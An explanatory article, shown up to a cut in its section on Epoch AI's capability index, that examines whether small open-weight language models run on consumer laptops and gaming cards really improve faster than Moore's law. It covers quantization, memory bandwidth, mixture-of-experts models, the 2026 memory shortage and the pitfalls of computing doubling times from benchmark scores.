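# How fast small AI models improve on consumer hardware, compared with the hardware itself

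## What is being compared: models, machines and rates of improvement

Open-weight language models are AI systems that anyone can download and run because their parameters, the numbers set during training, are published. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, a May 2026 community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, claims that these models have been improving on a laptop more than twice as fast as Moore's law, the observation that transistor counts double about every two years. Its evidence is a test score that doubled every 10.7 months on laptops whose maximum memory stayed at 128 GB.

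Whether that comparison is sensible depends first on what limits a model running on a laptop, which is mostly how much memory the laptop has and how quickly the chip can read it.

### Fitting a model into memory

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and needs its parameters again for every token. The machine therefore has to keep them in memory, where they occupy

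memory in bytes ≈ parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

plus some working memory for the context, meaning the conversation or document so far. At 16 bits each, a common precision for published models, 70 billion parameters need 140 GB. That is too much even for the 128 GB laptop.

Quantization gets around this by storing the parameters with fewer bits, which somewhat reduces the model's quality. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes how llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models locally, does this. In one of the simpler 4-bit formats, the program divides the parameters into blocks of 32, chooses one scale for each block, and replaces each parameter with a whole number from −8 to 7. Multiplying that number by the scale gives roughly the original value.

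At exactly 4 bits per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model would take up 35 GB. Real files are larger because they also store the scales and because the popular Q4_K_M format keeps some parts of the model at 6 bits. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026) lists Q4_K_M files for three models at 4.9 to 5.2 bits per parameter. At 4.9 bits, a 70-billion-parameter model would take up 43 GB, so about 40 GB is a fairer round figure.

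Kurt measured how much quality Meta's Llama 3.1 8B lost in thirteen formats, using five benchmarks. The 4-bit format Q4_K_M made the file 69% smaller and lowered the mean score from 69.47 to 69.15. One 5-bit format scored 69.92, above the original, which is probably noise, so the 0.3-point loss with Q4_K_M may well be noise too. The most compressed 3-bit format lowered the mean to 65.49 and the score on GSM8K, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, from 77.6 to 68.3. These figures come from a single model, and others may lose more quality at 4 bits.

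Working memory grows with the length of the context, because each layer of the model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token so far. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) calculates that Llama 3 70B needs 1.3 GB for this at about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB at 128,000, as much space as the 4-bit model itself. The model's design makes a large difference. Llama 2 7B needs 2.1 GB for 4,000 tokens, while the slightly bigger Llama 3 8B needs a quarter of that because it shares keys and values between parts of each layer. A laptop owner would notice this saving, although it doesn't show up in the parameter count.

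### How fast it runs

To generate a token, the chip has to read every parameter that the token uses. The arithmetic is light, two operations per parameter by the count in *LazyWeights* (2026), so the processor spends most of its time waiting for data. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the chip can read per second, then sets a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

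A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. If a machine has to read 40 GB of parameters per token and its memory bandwidth is 400 GB/s, it can generate at most 10 tokens a second.

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so its speed depends less on its total size. Its layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.8 billion total parameters and 128 experts per layer for the larger model. Each token passes through four experts per layer and uses 5.1 billion active parameters. The next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory, and the model file is 65 GB.

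OpenAI quantized only the experts, to 4.25 bits per parameter. About 3.6 billion of the 5.1 billion active parameters belong to experts and take 1.9 GB. The other 1.5 billion take 3.1 GB if they are at 16 bits each, an assumption that reproduces the published file size. The total is 5 GB per token, compared with 2.7 GB if all the active parameters were at 4.25 bits.

| Model | Memory for parameters | Read per token | Ceiling at 400 GB/s |
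|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 70 billion, 16 bits | 140 GB | 140 GB | 2.9 tokens/s |
| Dense, 70 billion, about 4 bits | 40 GB | 40 GB | 10 tokens/s |
| gpt-oss-120b, 5.1 billion active | 65 GB | 5 GB | 80 tokens/s |

Actual speeds fall short of the ceiling. *RUBATO* (2026), a paper on voice models, assumes that a chip achieves 75% of its rated bandwidth, which looks optimistic for small machines because *LazyWeights* reports 40 to 64% on a small Nvidia board. *The LLM Time Machine*, a personal website, gives speeds for two models on one 128 GB laptop, both in Q4_K_M. A model with 72 billion parameters ran at 8 tokens a second, and a later one with 27 billion ran at 22. The laptop's bandwidth of 614 GB/s would allow about 14 and 37, so both ran at a little under 60% of the ceiling. The rule overstates the speeds but predicts their ratio well, since the larger model has 2.7 times as many parameters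 and the smaller one ran about 2.7 times as fast.

All this holds only while the model fits in memory. Otherwise the machine must read the part that doesn't fit from storage for every token, and *LazyWeights* adds a separate term for that. Suppose 10 GB of the model's 40 GB are on a drive that delivers 5 GB/s. For each token, reading the part in memory takes a tenth of a second and reading the part on the drive takes two seconds. This is why people treat memory capacity as a yes-or-no limit.

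The wait before the first token depends on arithmetic speed rather than bandwidth, because the chip processes the whole prompt at once. Apple tested six models on two of its 24 GB laptops, one with the M4 chip and one with the M5. The M5 laptop has 28% more bandwidth and generated text 19 to 27% faster, but it cut the wait for the first token by a factor of 3.3 to 4.1. The measured gain from one hardware generation therefore depends heavily on whether one times prompt processing or text generation.

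The time a model takes to answer depends on how many tokens it writes as well as how fast it writes them. A benchmark score for a model that runs on a laptop doesn't include that time. OpenAI's smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 37% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, at its low reasoning setting and 92% at the high one, with the same parameters on the same hardware. At the high setting it writes over 20,000 tokens of reasoning per AIME problem on average, which takes nearly seven minutes at 50 tokens a second.

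### Doubling times

If a quantity grows by a ratio r over a time t, and grows at a steady percentage rate, its doubling time is

T = t × ln 2 ÷ ln r

A quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2 to the power 12/T each year. A doubling time of 24 months therefore means 1.41x a year, and one of 3.5 months means 10.8x. For a quantity that falls, such as a price, T is the halving time and the formula gives the factor by which the quantity is divided each year.

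The laptop score in *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* rose from 10 to 47 in 24 months. That is a 4.7-fold increase, equivalent to doubling every 10.7 months or growing about 2.2x a year. "More than twice as fast" means that the score doubled about 2.2 times in the 24 months Moore's law allows for one doubling. Over ten years, doubling every 24 months multiplies a quantity by 32, while doubling every 10.7 months multiplies it by more than 2,000. Transistor counts have grown 32-fold in a decade, but a score on a test with a maximum mark cannot rise 2,000-fold, which is one reason to be wary of calculating doubling times from test scores.

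### What goes in the denominator

A rate of improvement for models is nearly always a gain per unit of something, and studies differ in what they choose.

The laptop claim is about the best score that a model can reach on a fixed machine. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures something similar for a single gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, but expresses the result as a lag. The card can run models that match the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier. A constant lag would mean that local models are advancing at the same pace as the frontier, but it would not show how fast that is.

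Other studies fix the score and count the parameters a model needs to reach it. Measures of this type, such as "capability density", do not take hardware into account.

Measures of performance per watt include hardware progress. *Intelligence Per Watt*, by Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, divides a model's mean accuracy over a set of tasks by the mean power the machine draws while answering. It finds a gain of 5.3x between 2023 and 2025, and attributes 3.1x to better models and 1.7x to better chips. Comparing the 5.3x with Moore's law would therefore count hardware progress on both sides.

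Prices reflect even more factors. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, and lists economic forces, more efficient hardware and better algorithms among the causes.

The last common denominator is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year. Only the developer has to supply this compute, not someone who downloads the finished model, and a model trained with little compute may still be too large for a laptop.

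These measures can rank the same models differently. For example, suppose two hypothetical models, released a year apart, both score 60 on some test. The older one has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, while the newer one has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 16 trillion. The newer model writes twice as many tokens per answer, but each token is a quarter of the price, and the machine draws 60 watts while running it, compared with 80 for the older model.

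| Measure | Older | Newer | Gain in a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters for a score of 60 | 32 billion | 8 billion | 4x | 6 months |
| Price per answer | 0.4 cents | 0.2 cents | 2x | 12 months |
| Best score on a 12 GB card | 40 | 60 | 1.5x | 20.5 months |
| Score points per watt | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.33x | 29 months |
| Best score on a 24 GB card | 60 | 60 | none | none |
| Training compute for a score of 60 | 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP | a loss, 0.5x | none |

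The 12 GB card cannot hold the older model even at 4 bits, so the best model it could run before was a weaker one that scored 40. The 24 GB card can hold both models, so the newer one did not raise its best score. The training figures use the usual approximation of 6 FLOP per parameter per token of training text. By that measure, the newer model took more compute to train without scoring higher, because its developer gave a small model a great deal of extra training. All the rows are correct, but they show such different rates of improvement that a writer could use them to support either a fast rate or a slow one.

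### Scaling laws and hardware trends

The phrase "hardware scaling law", which sometimes appears in this discussion, conflates two different things. A scaling law in AI, as Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* explains, relates a model's performance to its training data, parameters and compute. In its simplest form, the error is a × C^(−b), where C is training compute and a and b are constants that researchers fit to experiments. If b is 0.05, doubling the compute lowers the error by a little over 3%. The formula does not include time, so the error it gives falls only when someone trains a model with more compute.

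Moore's law is a trend in how much hardware the same money buys from one year to the next. It doesn't predict how well a language model will perform. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, makes a useful distinction between the compute in a scaling law and how efficiently hardware and software can deliver it. The compute in a scaling law is "logical compute", the amount of computation that training requires on any machine. Lu thinks the analogy with Moore's law applies to the efficiency of delivering that compute.

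Small models complicate this comparison because each depends on two sets of machines, the data-centre chips that train it and the laptop that runs it. OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which are data-centre chips, to train gpt-oss-120b. Training a small model for longer improves it in line with scaling laws, and better data-centre chips make the extra compute affordable. Hardware progress may therefore have contributed to a model's score even if the laptop running it has not changed.

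## How fast consumer hardware has improved

The two-year doubling in Moore's law applies only to the number of transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. The law gives no rate for chip speed, for a machine's memory or price, or for how well a language model running on the machine answers questions. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* applies the law to test scores by reading it loosely, as "capability doubles every two years".

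Extra transistors let a chip do more arithmetic at once. But memory is mostly in separate chips, and its bandwidth depends on how many data lines connect those chips to the processor and how many bits each line carries per second. Memory capacity and bandwidth don't have to grow as fast as transistor counts, and in recent consumer machines capacity has grown much more slowly.

### Trends across many chips

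Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) has the broadest measurements. It draws on manufacturers' specifications for 47 chips that AI researchers commonly used between 2010 and 2023, and for 1,948 general graphics processors from 2006 to 2021. The general processors are closer to what people have at home.

| Specification | Doubling time, AI chips (90% range) | Doubling time, general graphics processors |
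|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 2.1 years (1.6 to 2.9) | 2.5 years |
| Speed of computation | 2.3 years (2.1 to 2.6) | 2.3 years |
| Computation per watt | 3.0 years (2.7 to 3.3) | 2.7 years |
| Memory capacity | 4 years (3 to 6) | 3.0 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 years (3 to 5) | 3.6 years |

Speed and computation per dollar double in fairly close to the two years of Moore's law, while memory takes much longer. Speed, doubling every 2.3 years, grows about 20-fold in ten years, while memory, doubling every four years, grows less than sixfold. Engineers call this widening gap the memory wall.

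These speeds are for arithmetic on 32-bit numbers. Chips also gained speed from special circuits for shorter numbers. On average, these circuits did 16-bit arithmetic about eight times as fast as the same chip did 32-bit arithmetic. That is three doublings, or about seven years of progress at the usual rate. Chip designers can shorten the numbers only a few times before they run out of bits to remove.

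Epoch AI has since updated its figures for two of these trends. With data to August 2025, it still finds that the speed of 16-bit arithmetic doubles every 2.3 years. It now estimates that computation per dollar grew 49% a year between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, a doubling time of 1.7 years with a 90% range of 1.4 to 2.3. The newer method divides the total computing performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. It measures performance as operations per second times the bits in each number, so using shorter numbers does not by itself raise a chip's measured performance.

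The difference between 2.1 and 1.7 years is weak evidence that progress has sped up, because the ranges overlap and the methods differ. Growth was also very uneven, at 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The newer estimate covers only data-centre chips, so it is more relevant to the cost of training a model than to the laptop that later runs it.

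Energy efficiency improved faster in the past. Saad-Falcon and colleagues cite work by Koomey and others showing that computation per watt doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2009, twice as fast as for the AI chips in the table. The 1.7x improvement that Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to better chips between 2023 and 2025 amounts to a doubling every 2.6 years, close to the rate for general graphics processors.

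### Two lines of consumer machines

Averages over hundreds of chips are a poor guide to what one person could buy, so it helps to follow the top models in two product lines, Apple's MacBook Pro and Nvidia's gaming cards. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* gives the MacBook Pro specifications. The Nvidia cards' memory sizes and the newer card's launch price come from Tom's Hardware's *GPU price tracking 2026* (2026), and their other figures come from Nvidia.

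| Machine | Released | Memory | Bandwidth | Launch price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook Pro, M3 Max | November 2023 | 128 GB | 400 GB/s | depends on storage |
| MacBook Pro, M4 Max | October 2024 | 128 GB | 546 GB/s | depends on storage |
| MacBook Pro, M5 Max | March 2026 | 128 GB | 614 GB/s | depends on storage |
| RTX 4090 card | October 2022 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | $1,599 |
| RTX 5090 card | January 2025 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | $1,999 |

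A graphics card's bandwidth is its number of data lines multiplied by the speed of each line. The RTX 4090 has 384 lines that each carry 21 billion bits a second, or 1,008 GB/s in total after dividing by 8 to convert bits to bytes. Nvidia increased both numbers in the RTX 5090, which has 512 lines at 28 billion bits a second each.

Applying the doubling-time formula to the first and last machine in each line gives these rates:

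| Quantity | Total change | Per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop memory, over 28 months | none | 0% | none |
| Laptop bandwidth, over 28 months | 1.54x | 20% | 3.8 years |
| Card memory, over 27 months | 1.33x | 14% | 5.4 years |
| Card bandwidth, over 27 months | 1.78x | 29% | 2.7 years |
| Card memory per dollar at launch | 1.07x | 3% | 24 years |

In both lines, memory capacity grew less than bandwidth. If it had doubled every 24 months, the M5 Max laptop would have about 287 GB and the RTX 5090 about 52 GB. The RTX 5090 actually has only 8 GB more than its predecessor. At 4.9 bits per parameter, with 4 GB set aside for context, that raises the largest model that fits from about 33 billion parameters to about 46 billion. Nvidia also raised the price by a quarter, so memory per dollar barely rose.

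These rates depend heavily on the start and end dates. Apple's M1 Max laptops of October 2021 already had 400 GB/s of bandwidth but at most 64 GB of memory. In the 53 months from those laptops to the M5 Max, maximum memory doubled while bandwidth rose by only 54%, so memory grew faster than bandwidth over that longer period. Laptop memory rises in steps, and the comparison with Moore's law starts six months after one. For graphics cards, extending the calculation to November 2026, when the RTX 5090 was still Nvidia's most powerful consumer card, lengthens the doubling time of memory from 5.4 years to almost ten.

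Cheaper laptops have also improved slowly. Apple's basic M6 chip raised the memory bandwidth of the entry-level MacBook Pro from 153 to 170 GB/s, but only in the versions with 24 or 32 GB of memory, according to iLounge's *M6 MacBook Pro's New Memory Bandwidth Feature Not Available*. The 16 GB version stayed at 153 GB/s.

### Laptops with more than 128 GB

Apple kept its laptop memory limit at 128 GB in 2026. The redesigned MacBook Pro that it announced on October 28 still has the M5 Max and the same limit, according to Engadget's *Apple's new MacBook Pro tops out at $15K*.

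AMD went further with its Ryzen AI Max+ Pro 495 processor, which supports 192 GB of memory, up from 128 GB in the previous generation. The graphics part of the chip can use 160 GB of that. Liu (2026), in *Early AMD 'Gorgon Halo' AI mini-PC packs 192GB RAM*, reported a small desktop with this processor at $7,099 in September. AMD's own version starts at $7,299 (Lilly, 2026, *AMD Ryzen AI Halo Now Packs Ryzen AI Max+ Pro 495*). Also in September, HP announced a laptop with the same processor and memory, the ZBook Ultra G3a. HP markets it as a workstation for professionals, though it also supports the home edition of Windows. If it counts as consumer hardware, the most memory available in a consumer laptop rose by half in 2026.

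HP advertises that this laptop can run models of up to 300 billion parameters. A model that size would fill all 160 GB at about 4.3 bits per parameter, leaving no memory for context, so the claim barely holds.

Memory bandwidth is a tighter constraint. Liu lists the processor's bandwidth as about 273 GB/s, but Lilly (2026) notes in *HP ZBook Ultra G3a Unlocks 160GB VRAM* that HP runs the memory about 6% slower in the 128 and 192 GB versions. That leaves roughly 256 GB/s, well under half the M5 Max's bandwidth. At that rate, a dense model that filled the 160 GB could generate at most 1.6 tokens a second, so the extra capacity is useful mainly for mixture-of-experts models.

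Desktops can hold far more memory, but at a high price. In late October, Apple began selling a Mac Studio with the M5 Ultra chip and 512 GB, starting at $22,299 according to MacRumors' *Mac Studio With M5 Ultra Now Available With 512GB RAM for $22,299* (2026). The memory upgrade accounts for $15,500 of that, according to BGR's *How Much Would It Cost To Max Out The New OLED MacBook*. The desktop maximum has not changed since 2025, when Apple offered 512 GB in the M3 Ultra version.

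### The memory shortage of 2026

Those prices reflect a shortage that began in 2025 and worsened through 2026. Three companies make roughly 90% of the world's DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. AI data centres need a specialised form called high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make from the same silicon wafers and sell at a higher margin. Manufacturers moved production towards it, which left less capacity for ordinary memory. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* cites a projection that AI data centres will consume about 70% of the year's DRAM.

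Estimates of the price rise vary with the product and the dates:

- A 32 GB memory kit on Amazon's US site went from $52 in June 2025 to $250 in September 2026, according to The National's *AI has developed a memory problem* (2026).
- A German laptop maker, Schenker, put the rise in laptop memory at sixfold in twelve months, as Morales (2026), in *DDR5 laptop memory prices surge 6X in 12 months*, reported.
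- The market tracker TrendForce recorded DRAM price increases of up to 98% in the first quarter of 2026 and expected another 58 to 63% in the second, in figures carried by The Straits Times' *Apple raises prices of MacBooks, iPads as memory costs skyrocket*. Together these could more than triple prices in six months.
- Some chips cost ten times as much in late November as a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips*, which reports that the shortage should last at least until new factories open in 2028.

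Device prices then rose too. Engadget reported that the same MacBook Pro configuration, with the M5 Max, 128 GB of memory and 8 TB of storage, went from $7,349 in March to $10,149 at the end of June. The RTX 5090 rose from $2,250 in September 2025 to at least $5,000 a year later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*.

The maximum memory in HP's laptops has increased, and so has the price. The earlier model, with 128 GB of memory and 2 TB of storage, sold for up to $4,049 in March 2025, according to TechRadar's *HP's ridiculously fast Ryzen AI Max+ Pro 395 laptop with 128GB RAM*. TechRadar's *HP debuts $7,449 Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 495 laptop* uses HP's cost calculator to give an estimated price of $7,449 for the model with 192 GB of memory and only 512 GB of storage.

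| Machine | Date of price | Memory | Price | Memory per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 card | October 2022 | 24 GB | $1,599 | 15.0 GB |
| RTX 5090 card | January 2025 | 32 GB | $1,999 | 16.0 GB |
| RTX 5090 card | September 2026 | 32 GB | $5,000 | 6.4 GB |
| HP ZBook Ultra G1a | March 2025 | 128 GB | $4,049 | 31.6 GB |
| HP ZBook Ultra G3a | September 2026 | 192 GB | $7,449 | 25.8 GB |
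| MacBook Pro, M5 Max, 8 TB | March 2026 | 128 GB | $7,349 | 17.4 GB |
| MacBook Pro, M5 Max, 8 TB | June 2026 | 128 GB | $10,149 | 12.6 GB |

The laptop prices cover a whole computer and the card prices cover only the card, so it is more useful to compare prices within each product line. All three lines offered less memory per dollar at the end than at the start, even though no machine got worse and two of the lines gained memory.

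Not every machine became more expensive. AMD's 128 GB desktop went on sale at $3,999 in June (Mujtaba, 2026, *AMD Tackles NVIDIA's $4679 DGX Spark AI PC*). In October, iBuyPower announced a 128 GB desktop with the newer processor at the same price (TechRadar, *iBuyPower enters AI PC market with gorgeous $3,999 AMD 'Gorgon Halo' PC*). For buyers who wanted memory capacity and could accept modest bandwidth, these machines were a much better deal than a gaming card.

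Some cheap new laptops have less memory than their predecessors. Engadget's *RAM prices are crazy high* reports that laptops with 8 GB returned in 2026, two years after 16 GB had become the usual minimum, and that TrendForce expects manufacturers to cut memory further to protect their margins. An 8 GB machine has little room for a language model. Engadget found that Windows alone used 80% of the memory on one right after startup.

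A shortage like this can cancel out progress in the models for anyone who has yet to buy a machine. The price of an RTX 5090 rose about 2.2x in a year. If the best model for that card had improved at the rate claimed for laptops, also about 2.2x a year, the score per dollar of hardware would not have changed. Someone who already owned the card would have gotten the whole improvement just by downloading the new model.

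Prices can also reverse quickly, which makes them a poor basis for a long-run trend. Hardwareluxx's *GeForce RTX 5090* (2026) reports that the cheapest RTX 5090 cards in Germany cost about €7,176 on November 30, after the same models had peaked at over €8,600 within the previous two weeks.

### Choosing a hardware yardstick

The machines of autumn 2026 rank quite differently by memory capacity, bandwidth and price. The table below compares three of them running dense models, with maximum speeds calculated from bandwidth alone. The MacBook price is for the redesigned 16-inch model with 2 TB of storage.

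| | RTX 5090 card | MacBook Pro, M5 Max | HP ZBook Ultra G3a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $5,000, card only | $7,399 | $7,449 (estimate) |
| Usable by the graphics processor | 32 GB | up to 128 GB, less what the system needs | 160 GB |
| 20 GB model | 90 tokens/s | 31 tokens/s | 13 tokens/s |
| 40 GB model | does not fit | 15 tokens/s | 6 tokens/s |
| 150 GB model | does not fit | does not fit | 1.7 tokens/s |

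Memory capacity limits which models a person can run at all. The MacBook Pro's capacity stayed flat from late 2023 to the end of 2026, so the fair hardware baseline for the laptop claim is constant capacity. Using Moore's law as the baseline would wrongly assume that capacity doubled every two years.

How quickly a model writes its answer depends mostly on bandwidth, which grew by 20 to 29% a year in these two lines. The wait before an answer starts depends more on arithmetic speed, which doubled about every 2.3 years. On battery power, computation per watt also matters.

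Judging whether more people can afford to run a given model requires the current price of a machine with enough memory, because launch prices had become badly out of date by late 2026. Data-centre price-performance shouldn't be used instead, because it can improve in the same year that a laptop buyer has to pay more for the same 128 GB of memory.

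## The best open model that fits on one consumer machine

Two series track the best open-weight model that a single consumer machine can run. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* uses Apple's largest laptops and reports a doubling time that makes local models appear to improve much faster than Moore's law. Epoch AI uses a gaming graphics card and reports that local models trail the best models overall by 6 to 12 months. Both results can be true of the same models, but the doubling time is much harder to defend.

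### Five snapshots of a laptop

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* identifies the best model that the most expensive MacBook Pro could have run at each of five dates. A model qualifies if its developer had released it by then, if it fits in 128 GB, and if it generates at least 5 tokens a second on the top MacBook Pro of the day. The author normally assumes a 4-bit file but also accepts files that compress most parameters to about 2 bits. The best model at each date is the qualifying one with the highest score on version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks run by a company that tests AI models.

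| Snapshot | Model | Parameters | Format | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 4-bit | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 72 billion | 4-bit | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 4-bit | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion, 5.1 billion active | 4-bit | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion, 13 billion active | about 2.3 bits on average | 47 |

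The rise from 10 to 47 gives the doubling time of 10.7 months. Most of that rise came in two jumps, in August 2025 and April 2026.

The author attributes the first jump to mixture-of-experts models. On an M4 Max laptop, a dense model with 70 billion parameters generates 8 to 12 tokens a second, while gpt-oss-120b, a mixture-of-experts model, generates 40 to 60. The design explains the higher speed, but not why the answers got so much better, because the older models already met the minimum of 5 tokens a second.

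OpenAI's model is also a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, while the three earlier models are not. Scores that Epoch AI collected in 2025, from an older version of the same index, suggest how much this matters. Qwen2.5 32B scored 26. A reasoning model that DeepSeek built on it and released four months later scored 41, with the same number of parameters and no experts. The two changes, experts and reasoning, help each other. A reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens before answering takes over half an hour at 10 tokens a second, so few people would use one on a laptop unless it ran fast.

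Two releases in the same week caused the second jump. DeepSeek V4 Flash fits on the laptop only because a developer known as antirez published an 80.8 GB version that stores most of the experts' parameters at about 2 bits each and the more sensitive parts at 8. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, a dense reasoning model, didn't need such heavy compression. It takes up 15 GB at 4 bits and scored 46. The author credits better training data and more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers.

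The near tie between these two models suggests that memory was no longer limiting the laptop. DeepSeek's model takes up more than five times as much memory but scores only one point higher. By this index, the owner of a 24 GB gaming card could run a model practically as good as the best one for a 128 GB laptop. The author nonetheless expects the 128 GB limit to be the harder constraint the following year.

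### Checking the entries

The March 2025 entry should be at least 16 under the article's rule. It uses Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 14, but Qwen 2.5 72B had scored 16 in the previous snapshot and was still available to download.

It should probably be higher still. On March 6, 2025, Alibaba released QwQ-32B, a dense reasoning model that needs about 20 GB at 4 bits. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, it scores 48 on the older version of the index, while Google's Gemma 3 27B, released six days later, scores 25. The article gives no version 4.0 score for QwQ-32B, so we don't know how large the correction should be. But at least part of the first jump came several months before August 2025, and it came from a dense model, not a mixture of experts.

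The October 2025 entry is also open to question. By then Alibaba had released Qwen3 235B 2507, a reasoning model with 235 billion parameters. It would take up about 67 GB at the 2.3 bits per parameter that the article accepts for DeepSeek's model. Willison (2025) quotes Artificial Analysis scoring it at 64 that August, and gpt-oss-120b at below 59. The order may have reversed on version 4.0 of the index, which tests different things. If so, the choice of the "smartest" model depended on which version the author consulted.

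These corrections don't change the headline rate, which depends only on the first and last scores. Replacing DeepSeek's 47 with Qwen's 46 lengthens the doubling time only to 10.9 months. Changing the starting score has a larger effect. The doubling time would be 12.2 months if Llama 3 70B had scored 12, and 9.4 months if it had scored 8.

Another problem is that none of these scores were measured on a laptop, because Artificial Analysis tests full-precision models on servers. The author estimates that a 4-bit copy of a dense model scores 1 to 3 points lower, and that the 2-bit copy of DeepSeek's model loses slightly more. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the earlier Qwen3.5 27B used 25 million tokens to run the whole index with reasoning turned off, and about four times as many with it on. At 22 tokens a second, a laptop would take 53 days to run the index with reasoning on.

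Allowing for this loss can make progress look faster. If the local copies score 3 points lower at the start and 4 points lower at the end, the score rises from 7 to 43, and the doubling time falls to 9.2 months.

The author also reports that the laptop generates text 30 to 50% more slowly past about 10,000 tokens of context, and that the larger mixture-of-experts models become marginal past 64,000. The 5-token minimum therefore holds only for moderate contexts.

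### Why the doubling time depends on the scale

A doubling time makes sense only for a quantity with a natural zero, such as the number of transistors on a chip. A score of zero on an intelligence index is the bottom of the scale its designers chose, not zero intelligence, so a model that scores twice as high is not necessarily twice as intelligent.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes a scoring choice that changes the ratios between models' scores but not their order. Version 5.0.1 of the index gives 15% of its weight to AA-Briefcase, a set of office tasks drawn from projects that run over several weeks. Models receive Elo ratings on it, as chess players do, with one setting of GPT-5.5 fixed at 1,000. Artificial Analysis converts each rating into a score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so that setting gets 0.25. Without the subtraction, it would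 get 0.50.

Adding a constant to both laptop scores has the same kind of effect. If the constant is s, the doubling time becomes

T = 24 × ln 2 ÷ ln((47 + s) ÷ (10 + s))

| Points added to both scores | Start and end | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5 to 42 | 7.8 months |
| 0 | 10 to 47 | 10.7 months |
| 10 | 20 to 57 | 15.9 months |
| 27 | 37 to 74 | 24 months |

The gain is 37 points in every row. With 27 points added, laptop models improve at exactly the rate of Moore's law.

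The problem is extreme when the starting score is close to zero. On the older version of the index in Epoch AI's data, Mistral 7B scored 1 in October 2023 and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters scored 53 in July 2025, so the score doubled every 3.8 months on average. If Mistral 7B had scored 2, the doubling time would be 4.6 months.

Results on real benchmarks differ just as much. *The LLM Time Machine* compares Qwen 2.5 72B with Qwen3.6 27B, released 19 months later, on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The table also includes the models' index scores from the laptop series, and shows how fast the scores doubled and how fast the gap to 100 halved.

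| Measure | Qwen 2.5 72B | Qwen3.6 27B | Score doubles in | Missing points halve in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index v4.0 | 16 | 46 | 12.5 months | 30 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 49 | 88 | 22.5 months | 9 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 71 | 86 | 69 months | 18 months |

Of the three measures, the index shows the fastest progress when compared by score but the slowest when compared by missing points. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so guessing earns about 25%. Counting only the points above that level shortens its score-doubling time from 22.5 months to 13.6.

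The score can't keep growing exponentially, because the index stops at 100. At the article's rate of one doubling every 10.7 months, a score of 47 would reach 102 after another year. The article instead forecasts "roughly 75" by May 2027 and presents this as a continuation of the same rate, but a score of 75 would require a doubling time of about 18 months. A linear trend of 18.5 points a year gives 65 or 66.

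### When the index changes

Artificial Analysis regularly replaces tests in the index, which can change a model's score considerably. On the August 2025 version, gpt-oss-120b scored between gpt-oss-20b's 49 and DeepSeek R1's 59. On version 4.0, it scored 33.

The laptop article takes every score from version 4.0 of the index, so it doesn't mix versions. Artificial Analysis moved from version 2 to version 3 in September 2025, not in early 2025 as the article says, and introduced version 4.0 in January 2026. This error doesn't affect the scores.

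Continuing the series is a bigger problem. Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.0 with version 4.1 in June 2026, a month after the article appeared, and had revised the index seven more times by November. No test from version 4.0 remains in its original form. The author had warned that the index would probably be rebased again, and that the forecast of 75 assumed it would not be. Checking that forecast in May 2027 will now require rerunning the old tests.

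### The same laptops on Epoch's scale

Epoch AI has an index that avoids some of these problems by reporting progress in points a year. Its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines many benchmarks by a method that Epoch AI's *Methodology* traces to educational testing, where students may have taken different exams. The method, item response theory, estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark. In its usual form, the expected score is

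score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

where k describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

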